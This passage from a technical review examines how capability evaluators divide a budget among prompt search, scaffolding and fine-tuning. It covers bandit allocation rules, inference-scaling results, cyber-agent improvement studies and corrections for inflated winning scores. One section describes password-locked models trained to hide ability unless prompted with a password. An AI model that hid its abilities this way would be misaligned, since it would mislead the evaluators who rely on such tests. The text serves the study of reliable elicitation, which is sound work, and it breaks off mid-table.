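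That algorithm needs to know the budget and roughly how high the best arm's score can get. *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits* (Xuan Li, 2026) removes both requirements when scores are noiseless. One of the simpler methods in the paper still needs to know the budget. It picks about √*K* arms at random, divides half the budget among them and spends the other half on the one with the highest score. In the running example, it would test two of the eight configurations for 24 units each, which is enough to reveal Recipe 2's value, but it has only a 25% chance of picking Recipe 2.

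Both papers assume diminishing returns. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) drops this assumption, but its guarantee depends on the particular curves and concerns cumulative regret. *Which LLM to Play?* (2024) is the closest in subject to elicitation. It studies how to choose among language models that are fine-tuned further each time the algorithm selects them, and assumes that their scores rise and then level off. It also aims for the highest total score, which isn't what an evaluator reports.

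### What the remedies would cost

No algorithm can distinguish a technique that will succeed late from one that will fail using a flat performance curve alone, so the evaluator has to either use other information or spend extra effort to avoid abandoning a technique too early.

The simplest protection is to give each family a minimum amount of effort before the evaluator can drop it. In the running example, if both training recipes get 10 units before they face a cut and the other six configurations get the usual 4, the first round takes 12 more units than halving's ordinary first round and leaves 52. Those 52 can bring both Recipe 2 and Scaffold 2 up to 28 units, with 10 to spare, and the reported result is 65%. But the prompts and the other scaffolds get little further work. Giving all eight configurations 10 units would use 80 of the 96, which is nearly an equal split.

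Automated machine learning provides some evidence for this. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that, on problems where the best arm changes, MaxUCB became competitive if it first pulled every arm a few times and ignored the results. Li and colleagues' algorithm needs seven pulls of each arm to calculate an average gain, which made it slow at the start of the same experiments but competitive by the end. With eight configurations, seven pulls of each would use 56 of the 96 units and still leave Recipe 2 three units short of its threshold.

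A minimum allocation that is slightly too low is wasted. Giving the recipes 8 units each would use 8 more units than usual and reveal nothing. It may therefore be better to set a milestone instead of a number, for example by keeping fine-tuning in the search until a run has at least improved the model on its training tasks.

The evaluator can also pay for set-up separately. Suppose 8 of Recipe 2's first 10 units go into building training software that both recipes can use. If the evaluator pays for the software once, before the search starts, 88 units are left and each configuration gets about 3.7 in the first round. Recipe 2 then needs only 2 units to reach 65%, so ordinary halving keeps it. The software costs about 8% of the budget, or $2,000 at $250 a unit, and the evaluator loses all of that money if neither recipe works.

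Counting set-up effort separately works only if the early period without improvement is spent on set-up. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost never succeeds has few successes to learn from, so its score can stay flat long after the software works. Nobody can set aside the right amount of effort for that period in advance, because nobody knows how long it will last.

Records from earlier models could help to predict when a recipe will start to work. If similar recipes began to work on earlier models after 8 to 12 units, the evaluator could keep both recipes in the search until each has had 12. That takes 16 more units than halving's first round, and the forecast uses none. Without such records, producing even six curves of 12 units each would use 72 units, three quarters of the budget.

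Forecasting an arm's later performance from its early results has a mixed record. Blum and colleagues propose using complete curves from past tasks to decide how quickly a search should abandon an arm. The best setting varied across 27 datasets, but on most of them the differences between settings were small compared with random variation. Yan and colleagues note that formulas fitted to the early part of a curve often predict the winner no better than the current ranking does. In their tests, the typical squared error of a fitted curve was more than ten times larger when the real curve departed from diminishing returns.

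A neural network that forecasts scores has the same problem if its training data contain no late jumps. Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger trained PS-PFN on artificial curves, none of which had a long flat start followed by a jump. An evaluator who has seen late jumps before could add them to the artificial curves. Even then, a new model may pass the threshold much earlier than previous models did, or may never pass it.

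Finally, the evaluator can bring back dropped techniques. If the team has saved its work on Recipe 2, taking it from 4 units to 10 requires only 6 more. But its score of 10% was the lowest of the four configurations dropped in the first round, so a second chance based on rank would go to another configuration. Bringing back both recipes takes 12 units. If these come from the last round, each of the two finalists stops at 22 units instead of 28. Scaffold 2 would lose a point or two, and the evaluator would report 65%. Bringing back all four configurations would take 24 units and stop the finalists at 16.

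Bringing back both recipes takes the same 12 units as the minimum effort, but the evaluator can wait to decide until it's clear whether the leading techniques have levelled off. If they have, the units taken from them would have added little. A dropped technique may also do better the second time, because the team can now combine it with an improved prompt or scaffold. The drawback is that an engineer who returns to a half-built training run after several weeks will need some of those 12 units to get it working again.

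## What experiments show about the returns to each family

Every allocation rule makes assumptions about how scores grow with effort, which experiments can test. Most published experiments cover one or two families. A cybersecurity study comes closest to an evaluator's full problem. It tested five ways of improving one agent on the same small budget, including at least one from each family.

### Five ways to use eight GPU hours

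In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker could improve a cybersecurity agent with eight hours on one rented H100 GPU, at a cost of less than $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, inside an existing scaffold.

The test was InterCode CTF, a set of 100 security puzzles from a competition for high school students. The answer to each puzzle is a hidden string, so a program can check the agent's answer. Wei and colleagues removed ten unsolvable puzzles and split the rest into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks of matching difficulty. Before any improvement, the agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds of interaction.

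| Method | Family | How it works | What eight GPU hours allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Scaffolding | The agent starts again after a failure | Up to 33 attempts per task |
| Longer runs | Scaffolding | Each attempt can have more rounds | 5 attempts per task at 50 rounds each |
| Prompt refinement | Prompting | The model studies its failed attempt and rewrites the prompt for that task | Up to 15 attempts per task |
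| Self-training | Fine-tuning | The model trains on its own correct solutions to development tasks | One training run and up to 3 attempts per task |
| Workflow refinement | Scaffolding | The model redesigns the scaffold, and development scores decide which design to keep | About three designs and a final test |

Prompt refinement helped most, raising the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 81%. Repeated attempts and longer runs also helped a lot, while self-training and workflow refinement helped less at this budget.

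Self-training was slow to improve results because it used three quarters of the budget before the test, with 1.68 GPU hours for collecting solutions and 4.30 for training. The agent had produced only 33 correct solutions to learn from. Five passes through them improved its test score, but ten passes made its answers less varied, so further attempts at the same task helped less.

Workflow refinement took about two GPU hours per design, mostly to test it on the development tasks. Only the success rate guided the next design, and on 54 tasks a rate near 58% has a standard error of up to 7 points, so a design that is 5 points better could easily look worse. Wei and colleagues saw performance swing widely from one design to the next, although the general trend was upward.

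The ranking also depends on the number of tasks. Making 33 attempts at each of 360 tasks would take about 80 GPU hours, but preparing the self-trained model would still take about six. Sometimes a failure changes the target system irreversibly, which rules out repeated attempts and prompt refinement. A longer single attempt still helps, but in this study the gains stopped at 40 rounds, after 2.53 GPU hours, partly because the agent got stuck repeating the same command.

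These results come from one model and 36 test tasks. Wei and colleagues chose each method's best setting by its test scores, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are. The budget leaves out staff hours because software ran every method.

The study gave each method eight hours. An evaluator with eight hours in total would have learned much less. An equal split would give each method 1.6 hours, which isn't enough to finish collecting solutions for self-training or to test one new workflow. Successive halving would give each method 0.53 hours in its first round. Either rule would have ended up favouring the methods that did best in the study, but only because the other two had no score yet.

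Repeated attempts are the one method here whose gains have to shrink. If the agent solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

and attempt number *k* adds *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>, which is always less than the attempt before it added. The average over many tasks has the same property. This is the shape that rising-bandit algorithms usually assume. The other four methods have no such guarantee.

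### Larger token budgets

Newer models can use much longer runs than Wei and colleagues' agent could. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with Irregular, a security company, in which recent models productively used 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

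AISI's researchers then looked beyond security in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, testing six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks. The models could submit several answers, and the software summarised their earlier work when it no longer fitted in memory. The last column of the table converts each average gain into a common rate, assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

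| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
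| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's small gain is misleading, because the usual budget was already close to the extended one. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise, since the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

A model counted as having levelled off if its curve was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. None of the ten models tested on AISI's short security tasks had levelled off at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving.

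Results on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, show that a new model can change the apparent shape of the returns curve. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau among seven models released up to February 2026. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%. In the later study, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

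Even when longer runs don't improve results, using the same tokens differently can. On HealthBench, the researchers compared one long run with ten shorter ones that had the same total token budget. The chance of getting at least one answer above the median score rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten shorter runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. Counting the best of ten answers makes sense only if somebody can recognise the best one, which is easier for a working program than for medical advice.

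On SWE-Bench Pro, ten shorter runs outperformed a single long run only once the total budget reached at least 23 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one, even at the full budget.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't. The return to further attempts therefore depends on feedback, so the evaluator has to decide whether the people who might misuse the model could check its answers.

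On a single hard task, the gains from a larger budget may grow before they shrink. AISI and Irregular measured the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, it fell as the budget increased, then rose again. Small budgets produced almost no successes because the runs ended before the agent could finish.

The AI Security Institute has also found a rough way to predict the token budget at which an agent might begin to succeed at a long task. Across security and software tasks, a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of security task that a frontier model could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. The relationship varies a lot between tasks, but an evaluator could use it to avoid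 giving up on a long task before the budget is large enough for any success.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffold designs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plays three roles: planning the work, carrying it out and reviewing progress. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan before it can use any tools.

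Starace tested each design with five models, aiming for three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. He had registered four predictions in advance:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| On Level 1, at least one model's best and worst scaffolds differ by 10 points or more | Supported: the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 23 points |
| More capable models have smaller gaps | Rejected: the largest gap, 28 points, was for Claude Opus 4.7 on Level 2 |
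| Planner-Actor-Rater beats ReAct on Level 2 but not Level 1 | Largely held for the Claude models, but there was no clear Level 2 advantage for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 |
| Planner-then-executor helps particularly on questions with files | Rejected: one of ten comparisons supported it, and that result disappeared when Starace excluded faulty runs |

A software fault stopped many of the Claude runs, mainly with the two more structured scaffolds. The 28-point gap for Opus leaves these runs out, which could exaggerate the gap if the fault occurred more often on hard questions. Counting them as failures gives a gap of 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two designs, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so its results reflect more than the order of planning and acting.

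Even so, the best choice depended on the model. With Gemini, the planner-then-executor scaffold had the highest Level 2 score, 86%, and was the cheapest combination at 23 cents per correct answer. With Haiku, the same scaffold scored only 23% on Level 1. Results from tuning scaffolds on one of these models would have been a poor guide to the other.

The effect of scaffolding also depended on question difficulty. With the faulty runs excluded, Opus's scores on Level 1 differed by only 3 points between scaffolds. Someone who tested the scaffolds on easy questions first to save money could have concluded that scaffolding hardly mattered for Opus and spent the remaining budget elsewhere.

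On Level 2, ReAct was the weakest design for Sonnet and Opus, even though it averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 6 for planner-then-executor. The study tested three finished designs, so it can't show how scores grow as engineers keep improving a scaffold. It does show that the starting design can make as much difference as a tenfold increase in tokens.

### How fast fine-tuning works

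Researchers have measured how much ability fine-tuning recovers in models whose hidden ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and compared the results with the models' performance when given the password.

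On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. On tasks other than multiple choice, returns flattened early, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four.

The final level of recovered performance depends on the quality of the demonstrations. When these came from a weaker model, performance levelled off below the tested model's true ability, however many demonstrations the researchers added. An evaluator might mistake this plateau for the tested model's limit, even though better demonstrations would still raise the score.

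Similarly, training a small fraction of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) can give much of the benefit of full fine-tuning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny part of a modern model. But total effort doesn't fall in proportion to the number of parameters trained, because even a run that changes 100 parameters needs data and working training software.

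Such quick results probably depend on the model already having the ability. *Bits That Count*, presented in 2026, distinguishes eliciting a capability from teaching a new one. When training elicits existing knowledge, a few bits of information from a single example can be enough to reach much of the model's maximum performance. If performance stays flat after a few examples, the evaluator doesn't know whether the training is faulty, the examples are poor, or the model would have to learn the skill from scratch.

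Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured returns to another resource, the labels that mark which answers are correct. They assumed that an expert label costs $1 and a less reliable label from a small model costs 10 cents, and looked for the best mix at each budget. The table gives Llama-3 8B's average accuracy on yes-or-no classification tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

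| Method | $5 | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt only | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Fine-tuning only | – | 60% | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| Fine-tuning with two examples in the prompt | – | 63% | 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% |

At $5, prompting was the only method that worked. At $17, it was within a few points of fine-tuning, and random variation between runs was large enough to hide the difference. At $4,097, prompting was about 30 points behind fine-tuning, a gap that a comparison at the smallest budgets would have given almost no sign of.

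The benefit of combining prompting with fine-tuning also changed with the budget. Adding two examples to the prompt raised fine-tuning's accuracy by 5 points at $65, by nothing at $257, and by 1 or 2 points at larger budgets. The examples seem to help the model identify the task, and a model with enough training no longer needs that help.

The amount of data needed to get started varies between models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 1,024 good examples elicited most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but didn't reliably elicit that of the smaller Llama-3 8B. Ten examples were enough for GPT-4o mini to reach 92% accuracy. Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's training service and the model's earlier training may explain part of that result.

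### Prompt search and reinforcement learning, apart and together

When no demonstrations are available, an evaluator can use reinforcement learning or have a language model search for better prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues compared the two in *GEPA* (2025), on six tasks with Qwen3 8B. Their prompt optimiser, also called GEPA, has a language model read records of earlier attempts, diagnose the mistakes and rewrite the prompt. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The table also includes MIPROv2, an older prompt optimiser.

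| Task | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several searches) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
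| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA, a prompt optimiser, beat reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks. But if MIPROv2 had been the best prompt optimiser available, prompting and reinforcement learning would have won three tasks each, and reinforcement learning would have had the higher average. The ranking of the families therefore depended on the prompt optimiser used as well as on the task.

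The comparison is limited because GEPA could use detailed feedback, such as error messages, while reinforcement learning received only a score. Reinforcement learning might also have improved further with more than 24,000 training attempts, and many projects use far more. The result is most relevant to evaluators who can't run that many.

Prompt search can level off because of how it chooses which prompt to improve. When Agrawal and colleagues always rewrote the prompt with the highest average score, they gained 6 points over four tasks. They gained 12 points when they kept every prompt that was best on at least one example and chose among those. The simpler search often found one good idea and then used up its budget on failed attempts to refine it. An evaluator who saw its scores level off might have given up on prompting, even though the cause was the search method.

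*Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt optimisation with MIPROv2 followed by reinforcement learning. Across three tasks and two small models, this improved performance by 11% on average, which was 5% better than optimising prompts alone and 3% better than reinforcement learning alone. The separate gains, about 6% and 8%, add up to more than 11%, so they partly overlap.

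The timing of prompt optimisation can matter more than the amount. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) compares several schedules on a hard version of HoVer with 221 test problems. Reinforcement learning alone scored 16.4%, and optimising the prompt afterwards raised the score to 19.3%. Alternating between the two during training reached 21.2%. Doing much more prompt optimisation before training did not change the final score.

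When the researchers gave the model from the alternating schedule a prompt optimised for the original model, its score fell from 21.2% to 17.9%. The model and the prompt optimised alongside it had adapted to each other. These differences are small for a test of this size, but they agree with Kim and colleagues' finding that alternating between training and scaffold search beats finishing one before starting the other.

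### What the curves mean for allocation rules

The assumption of shrinking gains is reasonable for average scores over many tasks. A curve that gains the same number of points with each doubling of tokens satisfies it, because each additional token adds less than the one before. But the extrapolation bound used by rising-bandit algorithms is very loose for such a curve. Suppose a model gains 5 points per doubling and has used 10 million tokens. The last million added about 0.76 points, so the bound allows for a further 68 points by 100 million. The real gain would be about 17. An algorithm that drops a family only when the bound rules it out would keep nearly all of them.

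The assumption is much riskier for a method that needs preparation, such as self-training, or for a single long task. Average performance can rise smoothly even when each task jumps from failure to success, because the jumps happen at different budgets. An evaluator who cares about one dangerous task faces one of those jumps.

The assumption that methods keep the same ranking is harder to defend. The order changed with the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, with the model on GAIA, and with the task in the comparison of GEPA with reinforcement learning. A minimum allocation for each method would protect those that improve slowly at first, but in Wei and colleagues' study self-training needed about 7 GPU hours to produce a test score. An evaluator with only 8 hours therefore has to decide in advance whether to try it.

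Results from earlier models are therefore a weak guide to which method will work best on a new one. The number of examples a method needs also seems to vary, ranging from ten to more than a thousand on MMLU.

None of these experiments let a bandit algorithm divide one budget among the three families. Researchers could test this with little compute by replaying recorded results, as Srinivasan and Menzies did with coding agents. Wei and colleagues' curves would be a natural place to start, although a rule that did well on them would have been tested on only one fairly small model and 36 puzzles. A replay also couldn't show how work on one family changes the returns to another unless the recorded results included combinations of families.

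## Choosing among prompts and scaffolds when scores are noisy

An evaluator who scores techniques on a limited number of tasks may drop a good technique after an unlucky batch of tests. The evaluator may also trust the winner's score, which is usually too high because a technique is more likely to win when luck has raised its score.

Small batches of tests often give misleading scores. A prompt that succeeds on 60% of tasks will fail at least three of its first five tests about 32% of the time, and a prompt that succeeds on only 40% will pass at least three just as often. In a safety evaluation, dropping the better prompt is more dangerous than overrating a worse one, because an inflated score errs on the side of caution. But an inflated score can still mislead an evaluator who is comparing two models or deciding where to spend the rest of the budget.

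### How much chance adds to the winning score

If 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on a separate set of 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is about 59%.

For *K* equally good candidates with *n* tests each, the expected inflation is roughly

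$$\kappa_K\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result (0.5 for a pass/fail task with even odds) and κ<sub>K</sub> is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Trying 100 prompts instead of 20 would raise the best score to about 63%, while giving each of the 20 prompts 400 tasks would lower it to about 55%.

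Usually some prompts really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, estimate that part with a formula from animal breeding. If the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of *s*, and independent test errors have a standard deviation of *e*, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average is

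$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

If 20 prompts have true success rates that average 50%, and *s* and *e* are both 5 points, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 63% and have a true success rate of about 57%. Picking it is still worthwhile because it is about 7 points better than a typical prompt.

The inflation can grow when a search keeps reusing the same tasks. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep a new version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of tasks. When the set had 16 tasks, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on 600 held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points. They found the same problem in the internal scores of GEPA, the prompt optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues compared with reinforcement learning. With 16 validation tasks, the gain at sorting bank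 customers' queries was 18.8 points as measured by GEPA's scores, but the real gain was 1.2 points.

A larger set of tasks makes the score more accurate, but it doesn't always lead to a better prompt. On a question-sorting task, Hu and Tang's loops gained 6 to 11 more points on held-out tasks with 256 selection tasks than with 16, but this took 16 times as much testing. GEPA's real gains didn't grow with the size of the set, perhaps because the smaller set let it try about ten times as many prompts for the same number of tests. An evaluator can therefore reasonably search on a small set, as long as nobody reports the resulting score as the model's performance.

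Requiring stronger evidence before accepting a change didn't help either. When Hu and Tang accepted only rewrites that passed a conventional significance test, the loops missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement on question sorting, because the test rejected too many good prompts along with some that had scored well by chance.

### Fresh tasks for the final score

Scoring the winner on a test set not used in the search removes the inflation. In the 20-prompt example, the winner's expected score on that set is 50%. With 100 test tasks, the standard error is still 5 points, but the score is as likely to be too low as too high.

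Scoring on fresh tasks removes selection bias only if the evaluator has already made the final choice. Someone who runs the five best prompts on 100 fresh tasks each and reports the highest score is selecting again, which inflates the score by nearly 6 points if the five are equally good.

Testing on a small set of unused tasks can correct a large bias in the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the latest one on 64 unused tasks, which took 128 tests, a tenth of the search budget. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the gain's typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Measuring a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred unused tasks.

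An evaluator with too few tasks to set any aside can estimate the inflation instead. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) does this for public leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 software tasks. The method draws 268 tasks at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and ranks the entries again on those tasks. It then measures how far the new leader's score exceeds that entry's score on all 500. After 5,000 repetitions, it multiplies the average excess by √(268/500), because scores on the full 500 tasks are less noisy.

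The correction lowered the score of the two entries tied at the top of SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked entries on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

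The method assumes a fixed list of entries, so it doesn't cover a search in which engineers read the failures on some tasks, write new prompts to fix them and then score those prompts on the same tasks. In such a search, the new prompts need to be scored on fresh tasks.

### The same tasks for every candidate

Fresh tasks correct the reported score, but they don't help the evaluator choose the right technique in the first place. Scoring all the candidates on the same tasks does, because an unusually easy or hard batch then affects them all. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, give the variance of the difference between two candidates' average scores on *k* shared tasks as

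$$\frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2-2\sigma_{ab}}{k}.$$

Here σ<sub>a</sub><sup>2</sup> and σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> are the variances of the two candidates' results, and σ<sub>ab</sub> is their covariance, which is large when the candidates tend to succeed on the same tasks. If each candidate is tested on its own random tasks, the covariance term is zero.

Suppose two scaffolds each solve half of the tasks and have the same result on 90% of them. If each scaffold is run on a separate set of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If both are run on the same 100 tasks, the standard error is about 3 points. Matching that precision with separate sets would take 500 tasks per scaffold.

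Testing candidates on the same tasks saves more when the candidates are alike. Two wordings of one instruction usually succeed and fail on the same tasks, but a fine-tuned model and a new scaffold may solve quite different ones. If those two disagreed on 30% of tasks, testing both on a shared set would be only as informative as testing each on a separate set about 1.7 times as large.

Sharing tasks also doesn't remove the noise from a model giving different answers each time it tries the same task. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) used automated methods to search for scaffolds that solve problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and scored each scaffold on three runs over the problems. The chosen scaffolds did much worse on the test problems than during the search, and all of them did worse than a simple hand-designed scaffold that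 asks the model for several answers and takes the most common one. On three runs, plain random sampling of scaffolds seemed to beat ShinkaEvolve, a much more elaborate search program, but after ten runs there was no clear difference between them.

### Bandits for choosing a prompt

Shi and colleagues were the first to treat prompt selection as best-arm identification with a fixed budget, in a framework called TRIPLE. In their main test, the arms were 30 machine-written prompts and the budget was 150 calls to the model, an average of five per prompt. Prompts chosen by successive halving had 15% higher test accuracy, in relative terms, than prompts chosen by dividing the calls equally. Successive halving beat UCB by 5% with GPT-3.5 and 6% with Llama 2.

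These gains are surprising given how little evidence halving used in the early rounds. Thirty prompts need five rounds, so each round had 30 calls and the first round tested each prompt once. On a pass/fail task, a prompt with a 60% success rate has a 40% chance of failing that single test. Halving probably dropped good prompts quite often, but with 30 candidates, only one of the good ones had to survive.

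The advantage shrank as the budget grew. At 30 calls per prompt, all the methods performed about equally well, because even an equal split could identify a good prompt. The averages also cover only 12 of the 47 tasks that Shi and colleagues tried. They left out tasks on which every prompt scored near zero or near the maximum. That makes sense for comparing selection methods, but a task testing a dangerous capability that a model barely has would be excluded too, because every prompt would score near zero. If every prompt fails every test, a bandit algorithm has no evidence for favoring one over another.

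They also tried 150 prompts with only 100 calls, too few to test each prompt once. In this test, the algorithms used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to predict the scores of untested prompts from those of similar prompts. The algorithms did 16 to 45% better than earlier embedding-based methods.

*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, by Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2025), uses a similar idea to fill in missing results. In one of its experiments, running all 205 prompts on all 784 school mathematics questions took 78 GPU hours. Of its two algorithms, the one that works better when the top scores are close predicts how a prompt would do on an untried question from the results of prompts that behaved similarly, then runs the next test where its predictions are least certain. Across six collections of prompts or models, the algorithms could find a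 top performer with 5 to 15% of the full set of tests. Dividing tests equally among the prompts or models needed at least 90% on some collections.

*Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a successor to TRIPLE, covers prompts that have to meet two goals. The researchers looked for the prompt that produced the best news summaries among those whose summaries were short enough. An evaluator could use the same method to find the best prompt within a token limit. The researchers compared bandit algorithms with an equal split of tests across 30, 50 or 100 prompts, with an average of 3 to 10 tests per prompt. In the most favourable comparisons, the bandit algorithms reached more than 80 or 90% of the best possible score, while the equal split reached 20 to 50%.

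Part of that gap comes from the scoring rule, which gave zero to any chosen prompt that clearly broke the length limit. The gap was much smaller on the related problem of finding all the prompts that offer a good compromise between quality and length. The bandit algorithms achieved about 90% of the ideal result there, and the equal split a little over 80%. With 100 prompts and only three tests each, one of the bandit algorithms did slightly worse than the equal split.

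### Choosing a prompt together with the number of attempts

The best prompt for one attempt may not be the best for several. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions, one easy and one hard. With the first prompt, the model answers the easy question correctly 90% of the time and the hard one 40% of the time. With the second, it is right 62% of the time on both. The first prompt has the higher average accuracy on a single attempt, 65% to 62%. If the model answers each question ten times and the most common answer counts, the second prompt is better, 77% to 63%, because voting helps only when the right answer is the most likely one.

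Mahmud and colleagues therefore define each arm as a prompt paired with a number of attempts, from 1 to 32. This turns 20 to 48 prompts into 640 to 1,536 arms, so their algorithm reuses results across arms. Thirty-two answers to one question can also be split into two groups of 16 or four groups of 8, so testing a prompt with 32 attempts also helps estimate how it performs with fewer. Otherwise the algorithm resembles successive halving.

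On six tasks, two of them artificial, the method beat an equal split, UCB and two simpler bandit rules at nearly every budget, and it found good combinations with as few as 5,000 answers. Choosing the prompt and the number of attempts together scored up to 25% higher than choosing them in sequence, and up to 50% higher than choosing only the prompt. These scores include a penalty for extra attempts, so the improvements don't reflect accuracy alone.

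The same study has an example of a good technique dropped too early. To save budget, the researchers tried giving each prompt a few single-attempt tests and keeping only the best prompt for further testing. This usually missed the best combination, most badly on a summarisation task. More single-attempt tests wouldn't have solved the problem, because the discarded prompts really were worse with one attempt. Keeping four or eight prompts was safer and worked well on small budgets.

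### Sparse tests while searching for a scaffold

Luo and colleagues study a search in which a language model keeps proposing new scaffolds based on the scores of earlier ones. Each search made 80 proposals and had 300 tasks for scoring them, so scoring every proposal on every task would take 24,000 runs. The scores are used both to guide the next proposals and to choose the final scaffold. Luo and colleagues argue that rough scores are enough to guide proposals and that the evaluator should save precise testing for the final choice.

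The EvalAlloc method runs the first ten scaffolds on all 300 tasks. It uses the results to pick 54 informative tasks, mainly those that some scaffolds solve and others don't. Each later scaffold runs on these 54 and on six more chosen for it individually. A statistical model fitted to the first ten scaffolds' results then predicts how the later scaffold would do on the remaining 240 tasks, so that all the scores are comparable.

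After the search, successive halving compares all the working scaffolds on the same growing list of tasks. It keeps 30 scaffolds after 30 tasks, 15 after 60 and 8 after 120, then picks the winner using results on all 300. It reuses every result from the search and runs only the missing tests.

The table gives average scores on separate test tasks from four benchmarks, with two search programs, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve. The percentages in brackets show what share of the full 24,000 or so runs each method used.

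| Method | ShinkaEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
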